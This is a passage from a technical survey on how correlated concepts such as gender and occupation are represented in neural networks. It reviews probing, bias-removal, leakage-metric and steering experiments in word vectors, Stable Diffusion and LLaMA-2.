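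These results favor support over independence, but less decisively than the theory might suggest. The best results on Shapes3D came from models that also kept an independence penalty, and the support penalty alone scored lower than the β-TCVAE in two of the five rows. The support penalty also helped a great deal when the factors were uncorrelated, so some of its benefit must come from something other than handling correlation.

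Correlation still did a lot of damage, probably because the network saw little more than a diagonal band of factor combinations during training. The sampling formula gives every combination a positive probability, so in theory the support is a full grid. But with σ = 0.1, a pair of values that differ by half the factors' range is about 270,000 times less likely than a pair of equal values, and a pair at opposite extremes is e⁵⁰ times less likely.

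### Later work on dependent factors

Researchers have since used the support methods mainly as baselines. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) treats Wang and Jordan's score and Roth and colleagues' penalty as two implementations of the same principle and compares a newer criterion with both.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) repeated the Shapes3D settings with one, two and three correlated pairs. Its method rewards factors that still give valid images when the network recombines them, which is close to using separability itself as the training signal. On a scale from 0 to 1, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlations and about 0.80 in each correlated setting. The paper describes the correlations as 0.1, but that number is σ, and a small σ means a strong correlation. With two or three correlated pairs, the DCI score is well above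 the best 2022 scores in the table (68.3 and 51.6 out of 100), but with one pair or none it is no better. The test used only three runs per setting and did not include the older method.

Theorists have also sought alternatives to independence. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can recover coarse versions of dependent factors if their density has sharp jumps that are independent of one another. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the data, so its criteria do not change when the factors become correlated.

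Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give hair length and gender as an example of concepts that are distinct but statistically dependent. They prove that a model can recover such factors if every combination of values is possible, small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions, and some technical conditions hold. For the position of a ball on a field, the first condition favors x and y coordinates over distance and angle, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle.

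The theorem assumes these right angles, much as the causal inner product does. The angles concern how factors change pixels and depend on how one measures distances between images.

### Correlated words in a small network

All of these methods add a term to the training objective to keep factors apart. Ordinary language models are trained without such a term, and they may also need to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. The usual account treats this interference as noise that a network should minimize.

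In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that interference can be useful when features are correlated. Their set-up, Bag-of-Words Superposition, uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and divided the text into about 1.8 million chunks of twenty lines or paragraphs. They represented each chunk as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words occur in it. This gave them exactly known features with correlations drawn from real text.

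An autoencoder compresses each list f into m numbers, with m much smaller than 10,000, and reconstructs it. Each word i has one direction wᵢ, which the network uses for both steps. The reconstruction of word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢᵀwⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), where the sum runs over all other words j.

The sum is the interference. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. If "December" and "Christmas" have a positive dot product, the presence of "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present.

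Suppose that two words always occur together and the network has one dimension for them. If it gives each word the weight 1/√2, each contributes a half to its own reconstruction and a half to the other's, so both reconstructions are 1 when the words are present. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas two perpendicular directions of length 1 would need a second dimension and squared weights that add up to 2. But if only one word did occur, the network would reconstruct both at one half, unless a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

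Weight decay is a common training technique that penalizes large squared weights. Giving each of 10,000 words a separate direction of length 1 makes the sum of squared weights 10,000, while projecting the words onto 1,000 shared dimensions makes it only 1,000. Weight decay therefore favors arrangements that exploit correlations, especially when m is small.

The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, forming groups such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Because neighboring months occur together more often, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near "December". The clusters and the circle of months also appeared in a small transformer trained to list the words in its input so far. A second text collection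 gave similar results.

The network relied heavily on other words to reconstruct "Beatles". When the researchers activated "Beatles" alone, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real chunks, the reconstruction was much better (R² above 0.5), and the other words improved it for 81% of the chunks containing "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

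This pattern did not hold for every word. In a model with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 needed the ReLU to filter out interference. The arrangement also depended on the number of dimensions. As the researchers added more, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, although the correlations in the text had not changed. Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement up to a higher number of dimensions.

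Every pair of words in this experiment is causally separable, in the sense that the researchers could switch each input on or off independently of the other. For example, a text can contain "December", "Christmas", both or neither. The network still gave correlated words overlapping directions.

The network reads and writes each word along the same direction. Because the directions overlap, activating "December" raises the score of "Christmas" before the ReLU, even when "Christmas" is absent. So a network can store a correlation in its concept directions, which can entangle two separable concepts. It is less clear whether this happens in a large language model, because its last layer can use different directions for reading and steering. Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate encoding and decoding weights to future work.

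They also show that structured geometry can arise without correlated inputs. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities like a map, because the task required their coordinates.

### When correlation produces right angles

A related toy model, first published in 2025, shows that correlation can constrain the geometry of features without moving them closer together. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had a third as many internal dimensions as classes.

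The inputs had one of three correlation patterns. In the first, they were uncorrelated. In the second, each class had a partner that became active with it. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbors tended to be active together. For each pattern, the team trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed the cosines between all class directions in each network. They then correlated the two networks' cosines for each of the 45 pairs of networks.

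| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Partners | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The ring made the networks' geometries very similar, while partners had a much smaller effect, especially in the larger networks. This is good evidence that correlations shape the geometry, because the researchers varied the correlations and compared the results with an uncorrelated baseline. Finding the same angles in several independently trained models therefore does not show that the angles reflect separability, since the models may have learned from data with the same correlations.

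The representations of partner classes ended up perpendicular to each other, unlike those of "December" and "Christmas", probably because the tasks differ. An autoencoder benefits when one word provides evidence for another, but a classifier has to compare the evidence for two active classes, and overlap between their representations would make that comparison harder. Statistical dependence can therefore produce perpendicular representations.

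If a language model's directions for gender and occupation were not orthogonal, the overlap could come from the concepts' correlation in text, the limited number of dimensions and weight decay. The overlap alone would not show that the concepts are inseparable.

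## Probing and removal experiments on gender and occupation

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes the linear probe as the standard tool for detecting social bias in a model's representations. To build a gender probe, a researcher collects texts about women and men, runs them through the model and keeps one vector λ per text. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b to make wᵀλ + b positive for texts about women and negative for texts about men.

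Training rewards only correct predictions, so the weights can reflect any difference between the two groups of texts. If the vectors in each group are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages.

As an invented example, suppose that each vector has a gender coordinate and a job coordinate, each equal to +1 or −1 plus noise. The noise variance is 1 for gender and 0.36 for job, and the true values have a correlation of 0.6. The job coordinate then averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men, with a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 within each gender. The formula, which holds only roughly here, gives the gender probe a weight on job that is 0.6 times its weight on gender, because job helps predict gender when the gender coordinate is noisy. A counterfactual pair that changes "she" to "he" and keeps the job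 fixed differs only in the gender coordinate, so a direction built from such pairs has no weight on job.

### Probes on clean data

A probe trained to predict gender can also use occupation, even when gender features alone would give perfect accuracy. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest data points. Logistic regression approaches such a classifier if it trains long enough on separable data. The proof assumes that gender and occupation occupy separate coordinates and that the gender coordinates suffice to classify every text. Under these assumptions, the probe uses occupation if occupation also predicts gender among the points nearest the boundary of the gender-only classifier.

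Four points are enough to see why:

| Person | Gender coordinate | Job coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 |
| Female surgeon | 2 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −2 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only the gender coordinate is always right and has a margin of 1. Adding half of the job coordinate moves the female nurse and the male surgeon away from the boundary and the male nurse and the female surgeon toward it. All four are then 1.34 from the boundary, and training selects this mixture because its margin is larger. This happens even if the four kinds of people are equally common, which makes gender and job statistically independent. Balancing a training set therefore does not guarantee a probe that uses only gender.

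### The French and Spanish test

If the French text in its training data is mostly about men, a gender probe could pick up language as well as gender. Word pairs avoid this problem, so Park and colleagues suggest that a direction built from them "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation".

To test their directions as probes, Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts of random length from Wikipedia. Each context ended just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as "musique" or "música". As expected, the French⇒Spanish direction gave mostly negative scores for the French contexts and positive scores for the Spanish ones. With the male⇒female direction, the scores for the two languages overlapped almost completely, so they could not be used to tell the languages apart.

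This is a reasonable check that the gender direction does not also track language. It doesn't test the claim about lopsided text, because the set-up didn't make the French passages more male than the Spanish ones. The experiment also had no ordinary gender probe for comparison. A more demanding version would train such a probe on French passages about men and Spanish passages about women, then compare it with the word-pair direction on new passages in which gender and language are unrelated.

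### Clean directions can give predictive scores

Even a perfect gender direction would separate French from Spanish on the lopsided passages. The score λᵀγ̄ depends on the context as well as the direction, and the French contexts in that sample are more male.

The same must happen with gender and occupation in any model that predicts pronouns well. The scoring formula makes λᵀ(γ(she) − γ(he)) the log-odds of "she" against "he". Suppose a model matches the shares in the online biographies, giving "she" 91% of the two pronouns' combined probability after "The nurse said that" and 15% after "The surgeon said that". The gender scores are then 2.3 and −1.7, and anyone who sees them can guess the occupation. Choosing a cleaner direction cannot prevent this, because the score is the model's prediction. The score would carry no information about these occupations only if the model favored "she" equally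 after both phrases.

Experiments can test whether the gender direction itself contains anything besides gender and, separately, whether gender scores predict occupation in some collection of texts. The older literature on word vectors mostly tested the second.

### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. They projected the vectors for occupation names onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro" and "skipper" were at the male end. Although the direction came from a counterfactual pair, the occupations' scores along it followed stereotypes.

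The paper distinguishes direct bias, such as "nurse" being closer to "woman" than to "man", from indirect bias between two gender-neutral words. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", plausibly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. The paper estimates that gender accounts for 67% of the association between "softball" and "receptionist", 20% of that between "softball" and "bookkeeper", and none of that between "softball" and "pitcher".

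The proposed remedy estimates a gender direction from ten word pairs and subtracts each neutral word's component along it, so "nurse" no longer has any projection on that direction. It also makes neutral words equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined what was left. They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors with the GloVe algorithm and tries to confine gender to the last coordinate, so that users can drop it. After excluding words that the two methods' lists marked as gendered by definition, such as "mother", they labeled the remaining words as male or female by their projection before the removal. They then ran several tests:

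- They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the labels.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on 4,000 others.
- They correlated each word's original projection with the number of male-associated words among its nearest neighbors, first for the vocabulary in general and then for professions.

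| Test | Word2vec, before removal | Word2vec, after removal | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbors | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbors, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three older association tests, which compare male and female first names with words for career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. All three associations remained statistically significant in both sets of vectors, though one only barely (p = 0.047).

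They conclude that the methods are "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They explain that removing one direction leaves most similarities between words unchanged, so words that previously shared a gender association remain close to each other.

### Two explanations for what remained

The results have two possible explanations. The removal may have failed, leaving gender information in other directions. Or it may have worked, and the classifier predicted each word's original gender association from occupation, topic and other traits that correlate with gender.

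Gonen and Goldberg's example fits the second explanation rather well. After the removal, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These words have related meanings, and a good set of vectors should keep at least some of them together. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both strongly associated with men but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. A method that removed every clue to gender associations would also remove much of what the vectors represent about jobs and hobbies.

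But some gender information probably survived. The most female-associated words in the word2vec test include "breastfeeding" and "mums", which is female by definition but was missing from the exclusion lists. Both explanations can be partly true, and the 88.88% accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes. Comparing it with the 50% expected from guessing makes all the predictive power look like leftover gender information.

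Removal can fail when it relies on a probe. In the four-point example, projecting out the mixed direction leaves each person with a single number proportional to job minus half of gender. The female nurse has 0.5 and the male nurse has 2, so we can still tell their genders apart. Kumar and colleagues found that repeated projection removed more information about the main task as its correlation with the unwanted concept grew, until the task classifier was guessing at random. But Bolukbasi and colleagues took their direction from word pairs, not a probe, so this proof doesn't explain the leftover information in their vectors.

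For Gonen and Goldberg's practical purpose, the difference between the explanations hardly matters. They worry about a résumé classifier that learns to prefer men, and such a classifier could use stereotyped hobbies as easily as gender itself. It matters a great deal to the question of whether gender and occupation have separate representations. (Whether a model uses the leftover information is a further question, which Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, address by steering.)

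An informative test would use outputs that differ in gender but not in occupation, such as pairs of French job nouns or biographies with swapped pronouns. After removing the gender direction, a researcher could train a classifier to tell the masculine from the feminine version for some occupations and test it on others. If the classifier succeeded, gender information would remain in the vectors. If it failed but the vectors still separated "nurse" from "captain", correlated traits would better explain that separation.

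As a second test, a researcher could add a copy of the corpus with every gendered word swapped, so that "nurse" appears equally often with "he" and "she", and train new vectors on the combined text. "Nurse" should still end up close to "caregiver". If the new vectors predicted the old gender labels about as well as the vectors in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment, topic alone could explain their result. Much lower accuracy would point to gender information left in their vectors.

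### The Oracle Impurity Score

Both tests replace the 50% baseline with one that allows for correlation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues build such a baseline into a general measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). They designed it for networks that predict human concepts and then use those predictions for a task, but the idea applies to any representation of a concept.

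The measure uses the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For k concepts, the calculation is as follows:

1. For each pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true label of j from the learned representation of i, and record its AUC on test data.
2. Repeat this with the true label of i as the input.
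3. Subtract the second AUC from the first.
4. Square the k² differences, add them up, take the square root and multiply by 2/k, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the earlier calculation with French nouns, guessing the job from the gender is right 80% of the time. Both concepts are balanced, so the true gender label also has an AUC of 0.80 for job. If all other entries match their baselines exactly, only the prediction of job from the gender representation can contribute to the score. With two concepts, 2/k is 1.

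| AUC for job from the gender representation | Difference from the true label | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

An AUC of 0.92 means that the gender representation carries information about job that the gender label does not. An AUC of 0.80 shows no such excess, although it is far above chance. As the last row shows, squaring the differences makes missing information raise the score as much as extra information does, so the individual differences are more useful than the total.

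Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the Oracle Impurity Score on 3,000 examples with five correlated binary concepts. In a pure representation, each concept was represented by a number between 0.95 and 1 if present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. In an impure one, the number's exact position within its range also encoded the values of the other four concepts. The score was 4.7% for the pure representation and 22.6% for the impure one. DCI disentanglement, which Roth and colleagues had used in their image experiments, fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%.

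### Later assessments of the score

The pure representation's 4.7% hints at a problem with the score, since a perfect result would be zero. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) criticize the score for this reason in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They tested models that they regard as free of leakage by construction, because the models learn concepts separately from the task and pass on only yes-or-no predictions. These models still had clearly nonzero scores, similar to those of models known to leak. The score also varied widely between repeated evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks.

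Part of the nonzero score could be genuine. If a model's yes-or-no predictions misclassify women as men more often when the women are surgeons, those predictions will be more closely related to job than the true gender labels are. But this would not explain the variation between evaluations.

Parisini and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the true-label baseline but needs no extra networks. It computes the mutual information between two learned concepts and subtracts the mutual information between their true labels. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The method scales both terms by the entropies of the variables and sets negative results to zero. For the leak-free models, this score was close to zero.

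They also checked how well the scores correlated with the accuracy that models lost when a user replaced predicted concepts with their true values. The new score between concepts had the higher correlation in five of the eight datasets or settings, and the Oracle Impurity Score in the other three. A companion score for information about the task had a higher correlation than the Oracle Impurity Score in all eight, but it measures a different kind of leakage. The new score's stability and zero point are therefore stronger reasons to use it as a measure of mixing between concepts than these correlations are.

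Researchers still use the older score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a measure of leakage on photographs of birds. A model with yes-or-no concepts and separate training scored 3.8%, so the nonzero baseline appears there too. One standard model in the comparison scored 4.69 ± 0.43, with a companion score of 66.25 ± 2.31. All four numbers match those for the pure synthetic representation in the 2023 paper, even though the data are entirely different, so this model's results are poor evidence until someone explains the match.

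### Fixing gender or balancing the sample

A simpler test is to check whether the gender representation predicts occupation among women alone and among men alone. If it predicts occupation only through the gender label, its AUC within each group should be 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading because, if 80% of the women are nurses, always answering "nurse" is right 80% of the time without using the representation.

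Another option is to balance the test sample. The online biographies include only 1,735 male nurses, so a balanced sample of nurses and surgeons could have 1,735 people in each of the four groups, or 6,940 in total. Gender would then predict occupation no better than chance, so there would be no baseline to subtract. Roth and colleagues used the same approach when they scored their networks on images with uncorrelated factors. However, the groups could still differ in other ways. Male nurses might work in different specialties from female nurses, and a classifier could use that.

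A positive result in any of these tests still does not prove entanglement. In the earlier example with hospital and garage contexts, the gender score identifies the scene perfectly, so it predicts the job of the next noun with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the noun's true gender. Within one gender, or on a balanced sample, the score's AUC is 0.74 instead of 0.5. Gender and job are not entangled in that model, but the score is a graded expectation that depends on the scene, so it contains more information than a yes-or-no label. The true-label baseline is more suitable for texts that state the person's gender, such as biographies with pronouns, where a clean representation only has to record what the text states.

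A negative result can also mislead if few texts mention gender. In Hai and Li's experiments on six open models, probes reached an AUC of about 1.0 on counterfactual pairs, but much lower values when only a fraction of the texts carried a demographic marker. Their model explains the drop. Suppose that 30% of texts mention gender and that the probe classifies all of these correctly. If we draw one woman's text and one man's text at random, there is a 51% chance that at least one mentions gender, in which case the probe ranks the pair correctly. In the other 49% of cases, the ranking is correct half the time by chance, so the AUC is 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755.

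This calculation places texts that don't mention gender exactly halfway between the two genders. A sentence about a nurse may lie closer to one of them because of stereotypes, so Hai and Li measure this leakage against occupation statistics. They also derive the smallest share of marked texts that can be detected with a sample of a given size. When the share is below this minimum, they argue, the test is too weak to show that the model is unbiased.

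### Breaking the correlation before measuring

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* changes the distribution of the representations instead of correcting for a baseline. It splits each context embedding into a part h∥ in the concept's subspace and a remainder h⊥ perpendicular to that subspace.

The paper's toy example concerns grammatical number. The model uses only two verb forms, "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3, and it represents the verb and its number on separate axes. Removing the number axis is the right edit. But "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, so the verb axis still reveals the number (0.88 bits of information). Reducing this to zero would require erasing the verb as well. The second explanation of Gonen and Goldberg's result is the same, with "nurse" and "surgeon" in place of the verbs.

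The proposed solution is a counterfactual distribution that draws the two parts independently:

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) · p(h⊥).

The method combines the concept part of one context with the remainder of another and computes the model's next-word probabilities for the combined vector. For gender and occupation, half of the surgeon contexts might receive a female component. This removes the usual correlation between the two parts, so the remainder carries information about the concept only if it affects the model's choice between the concept's values.

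The researchers applied this measure to GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, using an existing method called LEACE to find the concept subspace. The table shows the share of concept information lost when they removed that subspace.

| Concept and model | Ordinary distribution | Counterfactual distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Verb number, LLaMA-2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grammatical gender of French adjectives, French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

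The differences were small for these concepts but often larger for opinions in restaurant reviews, where praise for the food and praise for the service tend to go together. In one case, removal eliminated 27% of the information by the ordinary measure and 74% by the counterfactual one, so most of what seemed to remain was due to correlation.

In French, by contrast, 43% of the information about grammatical gender remained outside the subspace even after the correlation was broken, so the removal really was incomplete. It is unclear from the paper whether LEACE chose a contaminated direction or the model encodes gender nonlinearly.

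The framework also has a counterpart to testing within one gender, called containment, which requires that the concept subspace contain little information about the next word once the concept's value is known. The score for French gender was 0.93 out of 1, but the average over all concepts and models was 0.77, so the subspaces usually held information besides the concept.

These results depend on the model's output for vectors that it may never produce from real text. They also depend on the Euclidean inner product, which determines the perpendicular remainder. Applying the method to gender and occupation would require words or prompts that reveal the model's choice of occupation, and the experiments did not include any.

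## Intervention experiments: changing one concept and watching another

The most direct test of entanglement is to move a representation along one concept's direction and see what else changes. Wang and colleagues did this in the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician", the unedited model drew almost only men.

### Editing one concept in an image generator

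A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. At each step it computes a score, the direction in which to change the pixels so that the image becomes more probable given the prompt:

s[x](y) = ∇ log p(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the current noisy image, and the gradient is taken over y.

Wang and colleagues treat the score as the representation of the prompt. To change only the mathematician's sex, their method does three things at each step:

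1. It subtracts the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman", which gives a direction for sex.
2. It removes the component along this direction from the mathematician's score.
3. It adds the component that the score for "a person" has along the same direction.

The edited model drew both men and women. In a second example, the prompt was "a portrait of a nurse", and the new component came from the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". The model then drew androgynous figures, although none of the prompts described such figures.

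These edits suggest that sex has its own direction in the score despite its correlation with occupation. But the only evidence is example images, with no measurements of how often the edits changed the sex or whether they also changed anything else.

In the paper's larger test, Wang and colleagues combined seven subjects, such as a nuclear power plant, with seven styles, such as Baroque painting, to get 49 pairings that rarely occur in training images. They edited only the style component of each image's score and compared the results with two other methods. The first put both content and style in the prompt. The second, concept composition, added the whole score of the style prompt instead of one component. Ten people ranked the images by how well they matched the intended content and style.

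| Preferred result | Share |
|---|---|
| Editing only the style component | 47.6% |
| Concept composition | 16.4% |
| Direct prompting | 16.2% |
| None of the three | 19.8% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the preference for editing is clear. A model can therefore combine two concepts better than its response to a plain prompt suggests. However, the test included no common pairings for comparison, so the advantage might be unrelated to how rare the pairings are.

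### A stricter definition of separability

Why should such an edit leave the other concept alone? Wang and colleagues prove that it does if the image has a separate part for each concept. They call an image Y causally separable with respect to Z and W if it is an invertible, differentiable function of three parts, Y_Z, Y_W and ξ, with

p(y_Z, y_W, ξ | z, w) = p(ξ) · p(y_Z | z) · p(y_W | w).

Z alone determines the distribution of the first part, W alone determines that of the second, and the rest of the image depends on neither. The logarithm turns the product of these distributions into a sum, so each concept contributes its own term to the score.

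The definition allows Z and W to be correlated, since it describes only the distribution of images given their values. But the additive result covers only prompts under which Z and W are independent. "A nurse" qualifies because it fixes the occupation, no matter how uneven the split between the sexes is. "A hospital employee" leaves both occupation and sex unspecified, so the result does not apply if most of the nurses under that prompt are women and most of the surgeons are men.

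Sex and species fail this stricter definition. Male deer usually have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image can show sex independently of species. Yet the two concepts pass Park and colleagues' test, which requires only that the four outputs "buck", "doe", "man" and "woman" exist.

To test whether the difference matters, Wang and colleagues estimated a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then used it to give a nurse the sex component of "a man". The edit did not change the nurse's sex. They attribute this to the failure of separability, which is plausible because features that distinguish a buck from a doe, such as antlers, don't distinguish a male nurse from a female one. But the deer prompts also had a different setting from the nurse portrait. Repeating the edit with "a man on the grass" and "a woman on the grass" would have shown how much the setting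 contributed.

The stricter definition can also exclude gender and occupation. If male and female nurses wear different uniforms in the training photographs, the uniform depends on both concepts. So even if all four combinations exist, the same gender edit may not work for every occupation. For word vectors, Park and colleagues have to assume separately that one edit works throughout, by requiring the difference between "doe" and "buck" to be parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man".

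### Steering "king" toward "queen"

Given such shared directions, Theorem 2.5 of Park and colleagues describes what happens when a researcher adds a multiple c of the embedding direction λ̄_W to a context embedding. Two results hold for any causally separable concept Z:

- log [P(Y(w, 1)) / P(Y(w, 0))], the log-odds of Z with W fixed at w, is the same for every c;
- log [P(Y(1, z)) / P(Y(0, z))], the log-odds of W with Z fixed at z, rises as c rises.

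Suppose that W is gender and Z is language. Steering toward "female" raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi". It does not change the odds of "roi" against "king" or of "reine" against "queen", because the log-odds of Z within a pair are α(λ + cλ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_Z, and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 by Lemma 2.4.

Park and colleagues tested the theorem in LLaMA-2 with the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which differ in gender and capitalization. They had ChatGPT write contexts that should end in "king" and kept 15 where LLaMA-2 ranked that word first, including "Long live the" and "He sat on the throne, the". They computed the steering directions with the whitening formula and added them with strengths up to 0.4.

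The results matched the theorem. Steering along male⇒female raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and hardly changed those of "King" against "king". Steering along lower⇒upper raised the second and hardly changed the first. Steering along French⇒Spanish had little effect on either.

The 15 contexts make this look like more evidence than it is. Adding αλ̄ to any context changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

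α λ̄ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which does not depend on the context. All 15 contexts must therefore show exactly the same change, so each panel of the plot contains one measurement for each pair of words. The small change in capitalization is also open to the random-direction objection, since most directions in a whitened space with 4,096 dimensions would have little effect on the odds of "King" against "king". The increase for "queen" is more informative, because a random direction would be unlikely to produce it.

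The ranking of the most likely next words depends on the context. Before the intervention, the most likely words after "Long live the" were, in order, "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen". At an intervention strength of 0.1 the most likely word was "Queen", and from 0.2 onward it was "queen". By 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five.

This list also shows that the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately in LLaMA-2. Before steering, the model preferred the lowercase form of "king" but the capitalized form of "queen". With exact directions for gender and capitalization, the preference would be the same for both words. Steering should also have left the odds of "Queen" against "queen" unchanged, but the two words swapped places in the ranking between 0.1 and 0.2. The change in odds may have been tiny, since a small shift can reverse a close ranking.

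Steering also affected words outside the four. Before steering, the fragment "her" was the fourth most likely token after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", presumably as the start of "hereditary". At a strength of 0.2 it became the most likely, probably because it is also a feminine pronoun. The gender-neutral "monarch" fell from second place to below fifth at a strength of 0.4. Neither change contradicts the theorem, which covers only the odds within counterfactual pairs.

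### Correlation without entanglement

The theorem does not cover overall probabilities, which matters most when two concepts are correlated within a single context. In the list of ten French job nouns from the whitening example, most nouns for mechanical jobs are masculine and most nouns for caring jobs are feminine. Below, "mechanic" and "nurse" stand for the two kinds of job.

Suppose a context makes all ten nouns equally likely, so that the four combinations have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The true steering direction for gender is (1, −1). Adding 0.69 times this vector raises the score of every feminine noun by 0.69 and lowers the score of every masculine noun by the same amount. This multiplies the odds of a feminine noun against a masculine one by four.

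| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Male mechanic | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Female mechanic | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Male nurse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Female nurse | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| All nurses | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Nurses among women | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nurses among men | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The probability of "nurse" rises from 0.50 to 0.68, although the steering direction has no effect on occupation within either gender. It rises because steering increases the proportion of women, most of whom are nurses, so the change comes from the correlation between gender and occupation, not from entanglement.

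Evidence about gender would change the probabilities in the same way. A clue four times as likely for a woman as for a man would, by Bayes' rule, also raise the probability of "nurse" to 0.68. A steering experiment therefore cannot show entanglement by measuring only how often the model outputs "nurse". It must also measure the rate within each gender.

A general rule gives the size of the overall shift. When a small multiple t of a vector v is added to λ, the softmax changes the probability of each word y at the rate

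dP(y)/dt = P(y) · (vᵀγ(y) − E[vᵀγ]),

where E is the average under the model's next-word distribution. Words with an above-average projection on v become more likely, and the others become less likely. For the average of another projection, uᵀγ, multiplying both sides by uᵀγ(y) and adding up over all words gives

dE[uᵀγ]/dt = Cov(uᵀγ, vᵀγ | λ) = uᵀ Cov(γ | λ) v.

To first order, steering one concept shifts another concept's mean word projection by the step size times the covariance between the two projections. In the French example, the gender and job projections are the codes' values of −1 and +1, and their covariance is 0.6. A step of 0.69 in gender should therefore raise the mean job code by about 0.42, and the probability of "nurse" by half that, 0.21. The probability actually rose by 0.18, because the covariance shrinks as the nouns become mostly feminine.

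This covariance depends on the context, so directions that are orthogonal under the whitening formula can still produce an overall shift in a particular context. A correlation in the corpus doesn't guarantee a shift either. In the earlier model with hospital and garage scenes, gender and job are independent within each scene, so steering gender in a hospital scene would leave the probability of "nurse" at 89%.

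### Dual steering

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues later switched to judging steering by probabilities. They had used the log-odds between selected words, which can stay constant while both words' probabilities change. Log-odds can also mislead because the same increase can change a probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a word's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

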